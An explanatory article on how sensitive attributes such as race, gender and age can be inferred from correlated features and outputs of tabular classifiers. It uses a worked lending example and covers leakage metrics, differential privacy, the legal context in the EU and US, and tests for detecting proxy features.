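# How race, gender and age leak through correlated features in tabular classifiers, and how to limit it

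## How ordinary features come to reveal race, gender or age

Attribute inference means working out a personal fact that someone has not disclosed, such as race, gender, age or marital status, from other facts about that person. It matters in machine learning because lenders, hospitals and courts use classifiers, which are programs that assign a person to a category, such as "approve" or "refuse", based on the facts in one row of a table. Deleting the race column before training does not fully stop race from affecting loan decisions, because race is correlated with where people live, what work they do and what surnames they have. The remaining columns, and the decisions a classifier computes from them, therefore still contain some information about race.

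The sensitive attribute, S, is the fact that needs protection. The other columns are called public features, X, because an observer may know them or look them up. A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, from which someone can partly recover S. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, names ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can hold the same information as a protected attribute, and suggests that the length of a credit history could be a proxy for age. The target model is the classifier being assessed. It outputs either a hard decision (yes or no) or a soft score (a confidence between 0 and 1). An attribute inference attack is any procedure that uses the model to guess a person's S, even if whoever runs it means no harm.

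### A two-zone example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, split evenly between group 1 and group 0, and group is the sensitive attribute. The town has two zones, A and B. In group 1, 70% of applicants live in zone A, compared with 30% in group 0. The lender's model approves 80% of applicants from zone A and 20% from zone B. It doesn't use group as an input, and within each zone it approves both groups at the same rate.

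| | Live in zone A | Approvals in A | Live in zone B | Approvals in B | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 350 | 280 | 150 | 30 | 310 of 500 (62%) |
| Group 0 | 150 | 120 | 350 | 70 | 190 of 500 (38%) |

The approval rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% in group 1 and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% in group 0. Of the 500 successful applicants, 310 belong to group 1, so learning only that someone got the loan raises the probability that they belong to group 1 from 50% to 62%. Learning that someone lives in zone A raises it to 70% without any model, because 350 of the 500 people there belong to group 1. The decision reveals less about the group than the zone does, because it is related to the group only through the zone and matches the zone imperfectly.

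Real tables have many features, most of which only weakly predict group membership on their own. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. That correlation is too small to classify gender by itself, but a browsing history contains many like it, and together they predict gender much more accurately. Suppose each of several yes-or-no features is "yes" for 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, and the features are otherwise unrelated. A guess from one of them is right 55% of the time, a majority vote over 25 is right about 69% of the time, and a vote over 101 about 84%. Real features overlap, so accuracy usually rises more slowly than this. Still, because weak correlations add up, a column-by-column review can pass every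 feature and miss the proxy. Sharma, using terms from earlier work, calls a single revealing feature a simple proxy and a revealing set of features a complex proxy.

Deleting S often fails for the same reason. If a model used S and the other columns jointly encode S, retraining without S produces what *Classification* calls "an essentially equivalent classifier". The textbook calls this a redundant encoding. The chapter makes an exception for small, hand-picked feature sets, which may not contain good substitutes for S.

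### Three observers

How much the lender's model gives away depends on who is looking and on what that person already knows.

A colleague who hears only that the applicant got the loan can use that decision to guess the applicant's group. This is an output-only attack, and in the example it is right 62% of the time. The colleague has to know how approvals differ between the groups, and can estimate this from auxiliary data, meaning records with known sensitive values. In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) train a second model on auxiliary records to predict S from the target model's outputs, then apply it to people whose S they have held back. The attack's accuracy also depends on the form of the output. If the lender released each applicant's chance of approval as a soft score, 0.8 in zone A and 0.2 in zone B, the score would identify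 the zone, and the colleague could guess as accurately as the neighbour.

The neighbour, however, already knows every feature and so learns nothing more about an applicant's group from the decision. In zone A, group 1 makes up 70% of both the successful applicants (280 of 400) and the refused ones (70 of 100). The same holds for any model that does not take S as an input, because its output depends only on X and perhaps on chance, so P(S | X, output) = P(S | X). The imputation baseline is what the neighbour can guess from the features and auxiliary data alone. The name comes from imputation, the statistical term for filling in missing values.

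However, the neighbour must already know that zone A is 70% group 1, and a person with few records may not. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that an attacker with little data could guess better with access to a model than without it, because the model exposed patterns in the population it was trained on. But their models took the sensitive attribute as an input, so the finding does not directly apply to a lender who has deleted that column.

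If a model takes S as an input, an attacker can try to recover the value of S in a training record by querying the model repeatedly. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces the idea to a model for dosing the drug warfarin, where the predicted dose and a patient's known background attributes were enough to infer sensitive genetic markers. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for classifiers, in which the attacker knows the true outcome and everything else in a person's training record except S. The attacker submits the record once for each possible value of S and compares the outputs. Because the model was trained on the record with its real value, it is more likely to be right, and confident, when the attacker fills in that value. *Attribute inference attacks*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),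 defines the attack as one on "a training data record", which excludes the colleague who guesses S from a loan decision.

The literature does not name these situations consistently. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of model outputs, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) classify attribute inference as "model inversion", the reconstruction of private records. They also criticise papers for using "black-box" to describe attackers with very different access, and ask researchers to state who is calling the model, whose data is at stake and who the adversary is. Aalmoes and colleagues call the output-only attack "representation-based" and attacks that also use the known features "imputation-based". Success rates from different settings are not comparable, since a guess that is right 70% of the time would be a striking result for the colleague but no result at all for the neighbour.

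### Measures of leakage

The base rate is the share of a population that belongs to a group, here 500/1,000 = 50%. Sharma uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, which takes the odds given by the base rate and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times as common the evidence is in the group as outside it. Living in zone A is 70/30 = 2.33 times as common in group 1 as in group 0, so even odds of belonging to group 1 become 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70%. If group 1 were only 10% of applicants, the same evidence would turn odds of 1 to 9 into 0.26 to 1, a probability of about 21%, so most people in zone A would belong to group 0 even though the zone would be as strong a proxy as before.

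Plain accuracy is also misleading when groups differ greatly in size. With a 10% base rate, guessing "group 0" for everybody is right 90% of the time without using any information about the person, while guessing by zone is right only 70% of the time. Mehnaz and colleagues make the same point with an 80–20 split. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share guessed correctly in each group, so chance is 50% for two groups of any size. Guessing "group 0" for everybody scores (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, guessing by loan decision scores (62% + 62%)/2 = 62%, and guessing by zone scores 70%. Groups are this uneven in the census data that Aalmoes and colleagues use, where 90% of the people are white.

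Balanced accuracy can also mislead when a group is small. With the 10% base rate, it stays at 62% for guesses from the loan decision, although only about 15% of the successful applicants would belong to group 1. Jayaraman and Evans therefore report positive predictive value, the fraction of an attacker's "yes" guesses that are correct. They argue that the real danger is that an attacker can confidently identify some members of a minority, which an average over everyone can hide.

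AUC, the area under the ROC curve, suits soft scores because it needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random member of group 1 scores higher than a random member of group 0, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. With the lender's scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the group 1 member scores higher in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and ties in 42%, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70.

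Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another, without assuming any particular guessing rule. Between S and the output, it is H(S) + H(output) − H(S, output), where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable. For the loan decision, this is 1 + 1 − 1.958 = 0.042 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to identify a person's group. For the zone, it is 0.119 bits. The loan decision's figure can't exceed the zone's because of the data processing inequality, which says that nothing a model computes from X alone can contain more information about S than X does.

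In fairness research, demographic parity means that both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, here 62% − 38% = 24 percentage points. With this gap, the best attack that guesses a person's group from the yes-or-no decision alone has a balanced accuracy of (100% + 24%)/2 = 62%.

Equalised odds requires that the groups have the same true positive rate (approvals among people who would repay) and the same false positive rate (approvals among people who would not). Suppose that half of each group in each zone would repay and that the model cannot tell which half. It then approves 155 of the 250 people in group 1 who would repay (62%), but only 95 of the 250 in group 0 (38%), so equalised odds fails. Now suppose instead that the 310 approvals in group 1 and the 190 in group 0 went to exactly the people who would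 repay. Both true positive rates are 100% and both false positive rates are zero, so equalised odds holds. But the model leaks as much as before, because the parity gap is still 24 points and the colleague's guess is still right 62% of the time.

Differential privacy is a different kind of thing, a guarantee about a procedure and not a score for a model's outputs. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set O of possible results,

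Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. δ is a small probability of failure. A post on the blog *Ted is writing things* gives the example of an attacker who suspects that a particular person's record is in the data. With ε = 1.1 and δ = 0, seeing the result can raise a suspicion of 50% to at most 75%, since e^1.1 is about 3 and 3/(3 + 1) = 75%.

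The guarantee covers the effect of one record, but correlations depend on many records. Removing one group 1 resident of zone A from the lender's data changes the zone's share of group 1 only from 350/500 = 70% to 349/499 = 69.9%. A procedure can therefore hide whether that resident took part and still publish, almost exactly, the pattern that lets a neighbour guess everybody's group.

### The datasets that recur

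Most of the evidence on this subject comes from a handful of public tables.

- Adult has 48,842 rows and 14 attributes from a 1994 US census survey, with the task of predicting an income above $50,000; according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996.
- Census-19, which Jayaraman and Evans built as a larger and newer Adult, has 1,676,013 records from 2019 with 12 features and an income threshold of $90,000.
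- Texas-100X, by the same researchers, has 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the task is to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had.
- COMPAS, in the version that Aalmoes and colleagues use, describes 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida by seven attributes, and the task is to predict who will reoffend.
- MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, supplies the same researchers with 15,830 patient records, and the task is to predict who makes heavy use of medical services (more than ten visits or nights in hospital).
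- Folktables, a software package from Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, turns the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS) into five prediction tasks, with 1,664,500 people in the 2018 income task alone.

Adult is by far the most used of these in fairness research, and Ding and colleagues built Folktables because they distrust it. In 1994 an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole US population, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Nearly all the women and Black people in the data therefore fall below that threshold, and a standard logistic regression is right for 92.7% of women, compared with 85% of people overall. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with the original incomes and moved the threshold, the demographic parity gap changed substantially. Closing the gap also reduced accuracy significantly more with a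 threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. The $50,000 threshold may be part of the reason a defence loses little accuracy on Adult.

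## Which inferences count as a leak from the model

An attack's success rate means little without a baseline, which is how often the same guess would succeed under some other condition. An assessor first decides which condition to use. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model leaks because they subtract different baselines.

The easiest comparison is between an inference's accuracy and chance. In the lender example, the colleague's 62% is 12 points above chance and the neighbour's 70% is 20 points above it. By this measure the neighbour's inference is the bigger leak, although none of it comes from the model.

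Subtracting the imputation baseline removes what the observer could already work out. For the neighbour this baseline is 70%, so the model adds nothing. The colleague knows no features, so their baseline is 50% and all 12 points come from the decision.

A third possibility is to compare the model with the same model trained without the person's record. Any difference is due to that record. Dropping one applicant out of 1,000 would barely change the lender's model, so by this measure it leaks almost nothing about any one applicant.

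Retraining the model once for every person takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually compare an attack's accuracy on people in the training data with its accuracy on similar people outside it. Yeom and colleagues (2018) call this gap the attacker's "advantage" and prove that differential privacy limits it. Jayaraman and Evans use "advantage" for the gap between guessing with the model and guessing without it, and differential privacy does not limit that gap. An attacker can therefore have a large advantage by the second definition despite having almost none by the first.

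The imputation baseline also depends on how good the imputer is. An imputer trained on 50 records will give a low baseline, and the model will look leaky. Compared with an imputer trained on 5,000 records, the same model may look harmless. An assessor who reports a leak "beyond imputation" needs to say how many records the imputer was trained on, where they came from and what method it used.

### The warfarin attack under three comparisons

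Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of the gene VKORC1. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose from background facts and genotype. They trained it on 2,644 patients from an international research consortium, then tried to recover which of the three possible VKORC1 genotypes a patient had.

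Their attacker can query the model and knows the patient's actual stable dose, some or all of the patient's other attributes, and how common each value of each attribute is in the data. The attacker lists the complete records that fit the known facts and runs each through the model. The attacker then gives more weight to records whose values are common and to those whose predicted dose is close to the actual one, adds up the weights for each variant, and picks the one with the largest total.

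This attack was right up to 58% of the time, and its seriousness depends on the comparison.

| Compared with | How the attack did | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from how common each variant is (36% right) | 22 points better | The model leaks a great deal |
| A regression trained directly to predict the variant (about 63% right) | About 5 points worse | The model adds nothing for someone who holds such data |
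| The same attack on patients outside the training data | About 4 points better on the training patients | The model leaks a little about the people who took part |

The 22 points overstate how much the model leaks, because the attacker also knows the patient's dose. VKORC1 and a second gene, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in dose, so the dose is also a clue to the genotype. A fairer comparison would be with an attacker who knows the dose but doesn't have the model.

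The baseline in the second row is instead too high, because only somebody with data on thousands of genotyped patients could train the regression that scores 63%. This consortium published its records with the names removed, but Fredrikson and colleagues point out that other research groups keep equivalent data private and publish only the model. An outsider with only the model gets within 5 points of the accuracy that the private data would allow. For a hospital deciding whether to publish, the relevant baseline is how accurately outsiders could guess before publication, which is probably between 36% and 63%.

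Of the three, only the 4-point gap concerns the training patients in particular. It comes from comparing two groups of patients, not from retraining the model without each patient, so differences between the groups could explain part of it.

### The case that a population pattern is not a leak

Many researchers who work on differential privacy hold that only the third comparison measures a loss of privacy. Their argument starts from a stricter standard that the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977, under which nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this standard in general.

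The proof comes with an example about the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose her exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up that average and work out her height. They could have learned very little from the hint alone. The database makes this inference possible even if it has no record of Gross.

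The general proof starts from the premise that readers of a useful release must learn something they could not have predicted. Someone who knows the data can derive a random-looking key from that new information and use it to encrypt a secret about a person. The encrypted message is useless by itself, but anyone who sees the release can rebuild the key and read the secret. Adding noise to the release does not help as long as readers still learn roughly the right answers, because the encryption tolerates small errors.

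Dwork and Naor therefore defend differential privacy's relative promise, which covers only the effect of taking part, instead of the absolute one. They accept that "a bad disclosure can still occur", but withholding the person's own record would not have prevented it.

Smoking is the standard example. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) imagines a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer, which leads an insurer to raise the premiums of a smoker called Mary. The study has cost Mary money, but it would have cost her the same if she hadn't taken part. It may also help her by giving her a reason to quit. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) concede that people know more about the smoker after the study, but they argue that it did not "leak" the smoker's information, because its conclusions affect the smoker in the same way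 whether or not the smoker took part.

The study would be a privacy violation under a traditional standard in official statistics, which compares what people knew before a release with what they know afterwards. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this standard counts everything anyone learns from a release, including general knowledge, as a violation.

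The same argument came up over race in 2021. The US Census Bureau planned to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy, and a working paper by Kenny and colleagues questioned how much protection this gave. They predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the ethnic make-up of a person's census block with how common their surname is in each ethnic group. The predictions were as accurate with the differentially private data as with the 2010 census data.

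Ten specialists replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) that this was exactly what the system should do. They compare predicting a man's ethnicity from his surname and address to predicting his risk of cancer from the fact that he smokes. The predicted ethnicity can change if he moves across the country or changes his name, so they argue that it describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity and is not about him. To call the inference a violation, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, for the similar view that inferences about a distribution are "science".

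There is also a practical argument against counting the pattern itself as a leak. The only way to stop such a leak is to destroy the pattern, which is often what makes the model useful. Fredrikson and colleagues tested two differentially private methods for preventing the inference. Privacy budgets of 1 or less added enough noise to stop the attacker from predicting the genotype accurately. But in simulated clinical trials, budgets of 5 or less significantly raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes, to as much as 1.26 times the risk when every patient got the same starting dose. Budgets above 5 gave useful doses but did not protect the genotype.

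These arguments are strong against an absolute ban on inference but weaker against measuring what a model adds for a particular observer. Dwork and Naor call the adversary in their proof "arguably contrived", since the hint is built to fit the release, and they conclude that any discussion of disclosure has to address what the adversary already knows, which the imputation baseline does. The reply about moving house is also less convincing for race than for cancer risk. A smoker's raised risk falls if he stops smoking, but moving house doesn't change his ethnicity, which is what the person using BISG wants to know.

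### The case that it is

The opposing view also starts from Mary's premiums. If the harm is the same whether or not she took part, a guarantee about taking part does nothing to reduce it. In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) argues that such a guarantee leaves out a whole class of privacy violations. He defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment.

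Mühlhoff's main example is a social network on which a small share of users state their sexual orientation. With billions of users, even a small share gives the company millions of records that link orientation to "likes" and other behaviour. The company can train a model on these records and apply it to everyone else, including people who deliberately left the field blank. Individual consent cannot prevent this, because the model uses what some people disclosed to predict what others did not. Mühlhoff therefore wants collective rights over such models, and objects that EU law leaves companies free to build them from anonymised data.

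He answers the smoking argument with what he calls the "prediction gap". A study can establish that smoking and cancer are correlated in a population. An insurer that then treats a smoker called Alice as a likely cancer patient is betting on a single case, which the statistics alone do not justify. In the two-zone town, the 70% of people in zone A who belong to group 1 are a fact about the zone, and a guess that a particular applicant from there belongs to group 1 would be wrong 30% of the time.

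A prediction can therefore violate someone's predictive privacy even if it is wrong. This is awkward for an assessor, because every measure of leakage so far counts correct guesses. If the colleague treats all 500 successful applicants as members of group 1, the usual measures count the 310 correct guesses as the leak and the 190 wrong ones as failures. Mühlhoff would count all 500 as violations if unequal treatment could follow. His definition also depends on what somebody does with a model, so a score for the model alone can't show whether a violation has taken place.

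Mühlhoff criticizes differential privacy more strongly in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, which describes predictive and differential privacy as "antagonists". It suggests that companies promote differential privacy because it lets them go on making predictions while appearing to respect privacy. Differential privacy does permit such predictions, as Dwork and her colleagues acknowledge, but the claim about companies' motives needs separate evidence.

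Jayaraman and Evans make a narrower objection that is more useful to an assessor. Calling an inference "science" assumes that the pattern is public knowledge. The link between smoking and cancer is, but the make-up of one hospital's patients or one lender's customers may be confidential. If a model reveals such a pattern to outsiders, they can make better guesses about individuals, including people whose records were not in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans follow the computer scientist Graham Cormode in counting this as a privacy risk. Their experiments support this for attackers who have little data but can access the model's internal workings. In *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models*, Jayaraman adds that training with differential privacy did not reduce the risk.

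This objection means that whether an inference counts as a leak depends on who is likely to attack and what they can obtain. It does not make every inference a violation. An attacker who already knows the population well gains little from the model, and withholding the model would not remove the remaining risk.

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes regulating inferences directly. An organisation would have to justify "high-risk" inferences in advance, meaning those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. It would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences. Mühlhoff thinks this is too weak, because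 a well-supported prediction could pass the test and still lead to unequal treatment.

Much of the dispute is over who is responsible to whom, and for what. The smoking argument shows that Mary has no complaint against the study for using her record, but she may still have one against the insurer. A lender faces both kinds of complaint. Whether it exposed an applicant's record depends on how its model compares with one trained without that record. If the applicant is instead worried that people can tell their race from the decision, the right comparison is with what those people knew before. A lender whose model adds nothing to the neighbour's knowledge still approves 62% of one group and 38% of the other, and meeting a privacy baseline does not justify that gap.

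### Inferred attributes and proxies in law

European data protection law mainly covers the data that go into a decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt showed in 2019 that people had weak rights to see, correct or challenge what an organisation inferred from their data, and called inferences "economy class" personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They also found that Article 9, which gives extra protection to sensitive data, did little to protect people against sensitive inferences.

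The EU Court of Justice has since interpreted Article 9 broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian rule under which an ethics commission published declarations of interests online, including the names of people's partners. The Court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing sensitive data. In October 2024, in case C-21/23, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the customer might be buying them for somebody else.

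It is less clear how much of an ordinary loan file this covers. A partner's name is nearly conclusive evidence of sexual orientation, whereas living in zone A only raises the probability of belonging to group 1 from 50% to 70%. Neither judgment set a percentage at which a proxy becomes sensitive data. Article 9 covers racial or ethnic origin but not gender, age or marital status, so it gives no extra protection to a feature that reveals age.

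In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone the 2022 ruling, but the Commission left that change out of the published proposal. It did propose narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the individual. A lender knows who its applicants are, so this change would matter more for outsiders who receive its data without names.

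US fair-lending law is about unequal treatment, not secrecy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, sex, age and marital status. Using a proxy to disadvantage a group is disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact requires no intent and arises when a neutral rule, such as approving by zone, disproportionately harms one group and the lender cannot show that the rule serves a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory rule would not meet.

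In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims. Under the proposal, lenders would still be liable for proxies that they design or apply intending to favour or disfavour a group. A lender needs to check the current text of the Bureau's Regulation B, which implements the Act, before assuming that disparate impact claims are or are not allowed. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims.

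Some states have moved the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that set out how disparate impact claims work under its discrimination law, including in lending. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, partly over an underwriting model that used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this feature put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, although it describes the college and does not record the applicant's race.

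## Finding the features that stand in for a sensitive attribute

Models can predict a person's race and gender from ordinary shopping habits with high accuracy. Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, used a yearly market survey of 15,000 to 22,000 American adults. Each year's survey had 7,000 to 9,400 variables on what people buy, use or own, and about 1,000 on the magazines, television programmes and films they choose. For each year, Bertrand and Kamenica drew equal numbers of people from two groups, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained three kinds of model on 70% of these people, combined the models' predictions, and measured their accuracy on the other 30%.

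In Bertrand and Kamenica's study, purchases correctly predicted whether someone was white about 79% of the time in 1992 and 87% in 2016. Purchases also correctly distinguished people in the top quarter of household income from those in the bottom quarter 85% to 89% of the time, compared with about 80% for media habits. Purchases predicted gender almost perfectly, even after the researchers dropped every item that was more than 75% accurate on its own.

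Single items predicted much less accurately. The best film for guessing income in 1998 was *Jerry Maguire*, which was right 58.7% of the time. In 2009, whether someone watched *The O'Reilly Factor* predicted their politics 57% of the time, while the full list of programmes they watched did so 71% of the time. Owning an iPhone in 2016 predicted income only 69.8% of the time, though that was unusually high for one brand.

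These figures are balanced accuracies, so they can overstate how reliably a model identifies members of a small group. If a group were 10% of the population and a model were 87% accurate for both members and non-members, only 43% of the people it assigned to the group would belong to it. Comparing the richest quarter with the poorest also makes income easier to guess than it would be across the whole population.

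A standard loan file can carry information about ethnicity. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) added artificial bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants to real mortgage decisions, then trained a model on the biased decisions. The model's inputs were standard underwriting variables and did not include ethnicity, but those variables correlated with ethnicity strongly enough for the model to reproduce the bias. The experiment doesn't show how accurately the variables predict an individual applicant's ethnicity.

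### Screening one feature at a time

The simplest way to look for proxies is to measure how strongly each column is associated with S. Sharma cites a study of fair-lending programmes in which lenders looked for variables "highly correlated with a prohibited basis" and kept green, yellow and red lists. Practitioners in that study complained that regulators gave them no concrete cut-offs.

Correlation and AUC summarise a feature over everybody, so they can miss rare values that reveal group membership. Suppose a column contains "yes" for a small share of a group and never for anyone else. The column's overall association with the group is weak, but every "yes" identifies a member. A decision tree can split on that value and treat those people differently.

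Sharma therefore proposes a test based on a feature's most revealing region. Each value of a categorical feature is a region. For a numeric feature, the assessor can sort the records and cut them into equal-sized bins. The test finds the highest share of group members in any region and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold T.

The test's result depends on bin size. A single bin holding everybody gives only the base rate, and bins of one record each always produce a highest share of 100%. Smaller bins find smaller pockets but also flag more features by chance. The test takes the highest of many noisy estimates, so it tends to overstate the true share, especially in small bins. Sharma recommends comparing T with the lower end of a confidence interval for the share rather than with the estimated share itself.

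### Setting the threshold

A fixed threshold such as 95% treats groups of different sizes unequally. Bayes' rule shows why: with a base rate of π and evidence of strength B, the odds of belonging to the group are B × π/(1 − π). Turning those odds back into a share gives Sharma's threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The assessor fixes B, the strength of evidence that makes a feature a proxy, and calculates a separate T for each group.

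| Group's share of the population | Evidence (B) that a fixed 95% cut-off demands | Threshold T if B is fixed at 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 20% | 76 | 82.6% |
| 3% | about 614 | 37.0% |

With a fixed 95% cut-off, a feature has to be about 32 times as revealing to count as a proxy for a group that makes up 3% of the population as for one that makes up half. The cut-off would therefore protect the smallest groups least.

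Sharma compared the test with other measures on 10,000 artificial records, 20% of which belonged to the group. The group's share rose steadily along one feature. In another, it jumped in a pocket near the middle of the range that held a tenth of the records. A third was a yes-or-no feature with one value that applied to 1% of people. Sharma built each feature so that its most revealing region had a strength of 19.

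| Feature | Highest share | Cramér's V | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Local pocket | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

AUC and correlation almost completely miss the pocket, even though it contains about 826 of the 2,000 group members. Group members in the pocket have middling values of the feature, so ranking people by it does not separate the groups. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores order, detects the pocket but is low for the rare value. Mutual information is also low for the rare value, at less than a twentieth of its level for the ramp.

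The low scores for the rare value are reasonable because it reveals little about the group as a whole. Only about 100 people have it, and about 83 of them are among the group's 2,000 members. Mutual information is useful for assessing how much a column leaks in total. The highest share is better for finding people whom an attacker could identify with confidence, the danger that Jayaraman and Evans stress.

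All three highest shares are also below the 0.826 threshold, although Sharma built the features to sit exactly on it. One reason is that a pocket split between two bins is diluted in both, so the test can miss a borderline proxy. At a strength of 40, the pocket scored 0.86, above the threshold, while its AUC was still 0.52.

### What the test finds in Adult

Sharma then ran the test on the Adult census data with B = 19. It flagged "Husband" as a proxy for being male, since virtually all 19,716 people with that value were men, and "Wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged work in private household service, where 94% of the 242 workers were women. It did not flag being married to a civilian spouse, because 89% of people with that value were men and the full table was already 67% male. But that value's mutual information with sex was almost twice that of "Wife".

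Country of birth shows more clearly why the measure matters. "United States" had the highest mutual information of any value with being Asian or a Pacific Islander, but only 1% of the 43,832 people it covers belong to the group, so it is mainly useful for ruling membership out. The test instead flagged nine other places of birth, including the Philippines (95% in the group), China (98%), India (82%) and Japan (58%). Applying a fixed 95% cut-off to the same lower confidence bounds would have flagged none of the nine, although together they account for more than half of the Asian and Pacific Islander people in the table.

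The value of 19 for B is only an illustration, and the choice of B strongly affects which features pass Sharma's test. A feature can pass and still produce a large difference between groups. In the two-zone town, living in zone A is evidence of strength 2.33, so the zone passes at B = 19, where the threshold is 95%, and even at B = 3, where it is 75%. Yet the zone accounts for the lender's entire 24-point gap in approvals.

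In the Folktables income data for California, Sharma used B = 3 and found that having no high-school diploma was a proxy for "some other race", a census category covering 11.7% of the people. The lower bound for the group's share of people without a diploma was 29%, just above the 28% threshold. With B = 19, the threshold would have been about 72%, and education would not have been flagged as a proxy.

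Sharma suggests basing B on features, such as credit scores, that lenders and regulators already accept despite differences between groups. This makes the test consistent with current practice but also builds in that practice's errors. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, which include a way to adjust flagged features so that a lender can keep using them. Under this proposal the lender chooses B, and it benefits if few features fail the test. An assessor can address this by reporting the strength of evidence for each feature, so that readers can apply a different cut-off.

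### Predicting the attribute from all the features together

Testing features one at a time cannot find a proxy that exists only in a combination of features. Suppose everyone in group 1 either rents in zone A or owns a home in zone B, and everyone in group 0 either owns in zone A or rents in zone B, with each group split evenly between its two options. Zone alone gives no information about a person's group, and neither does whether they rent or own, but the two columns together determine the group exactly.

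Training a model to predict S from all the other columns can reveal such combinations. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues turned this into a test of a whole table in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). They train a classifier to minimize its balanced error, which is 100% minus its balanced accuracy. An error near 50% suggests that the features contain little information about S.

They link this error to the "80% rule", a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the other's. Let β be the success rate in the disadvantaged group. For the process to break the rule, the other group's rate must be more than β/0.8 = 1.25β, so the demographic parity gap must be more than β/4. As with the colleague who hears only the loan decision, someone can use a gap of that size to guess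 S with a balanced error of less than

1/2 − β/8

The decision is calculated from the features, so anyone who has the features can guess S at least as well as someone who has only the decision. If the best possible predictor of S from those features has a higher error than this, no model that uses them and has that β can break the 80% rule.

In the lender's case β is 38%, so the limit is 50% − 4.75% = 45.25%. Guessing by zone has an error of 30%, which is below the limit, so the table fails. The lender's decisions do break the rule, because 38% is only 61% of 62%.

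This standard is hard to meet. With β at 38%, a table passes only if the best predictor's balanced accuracy is below 54.75%. The limit gets tighter as fewer people succeed, and falls to 50.6% when β is 5%. For comparison, a baby's first name alone predicted whether the mother was white 63% to 65% of the time in California in 2016, according to Bertrand and Kamenica.

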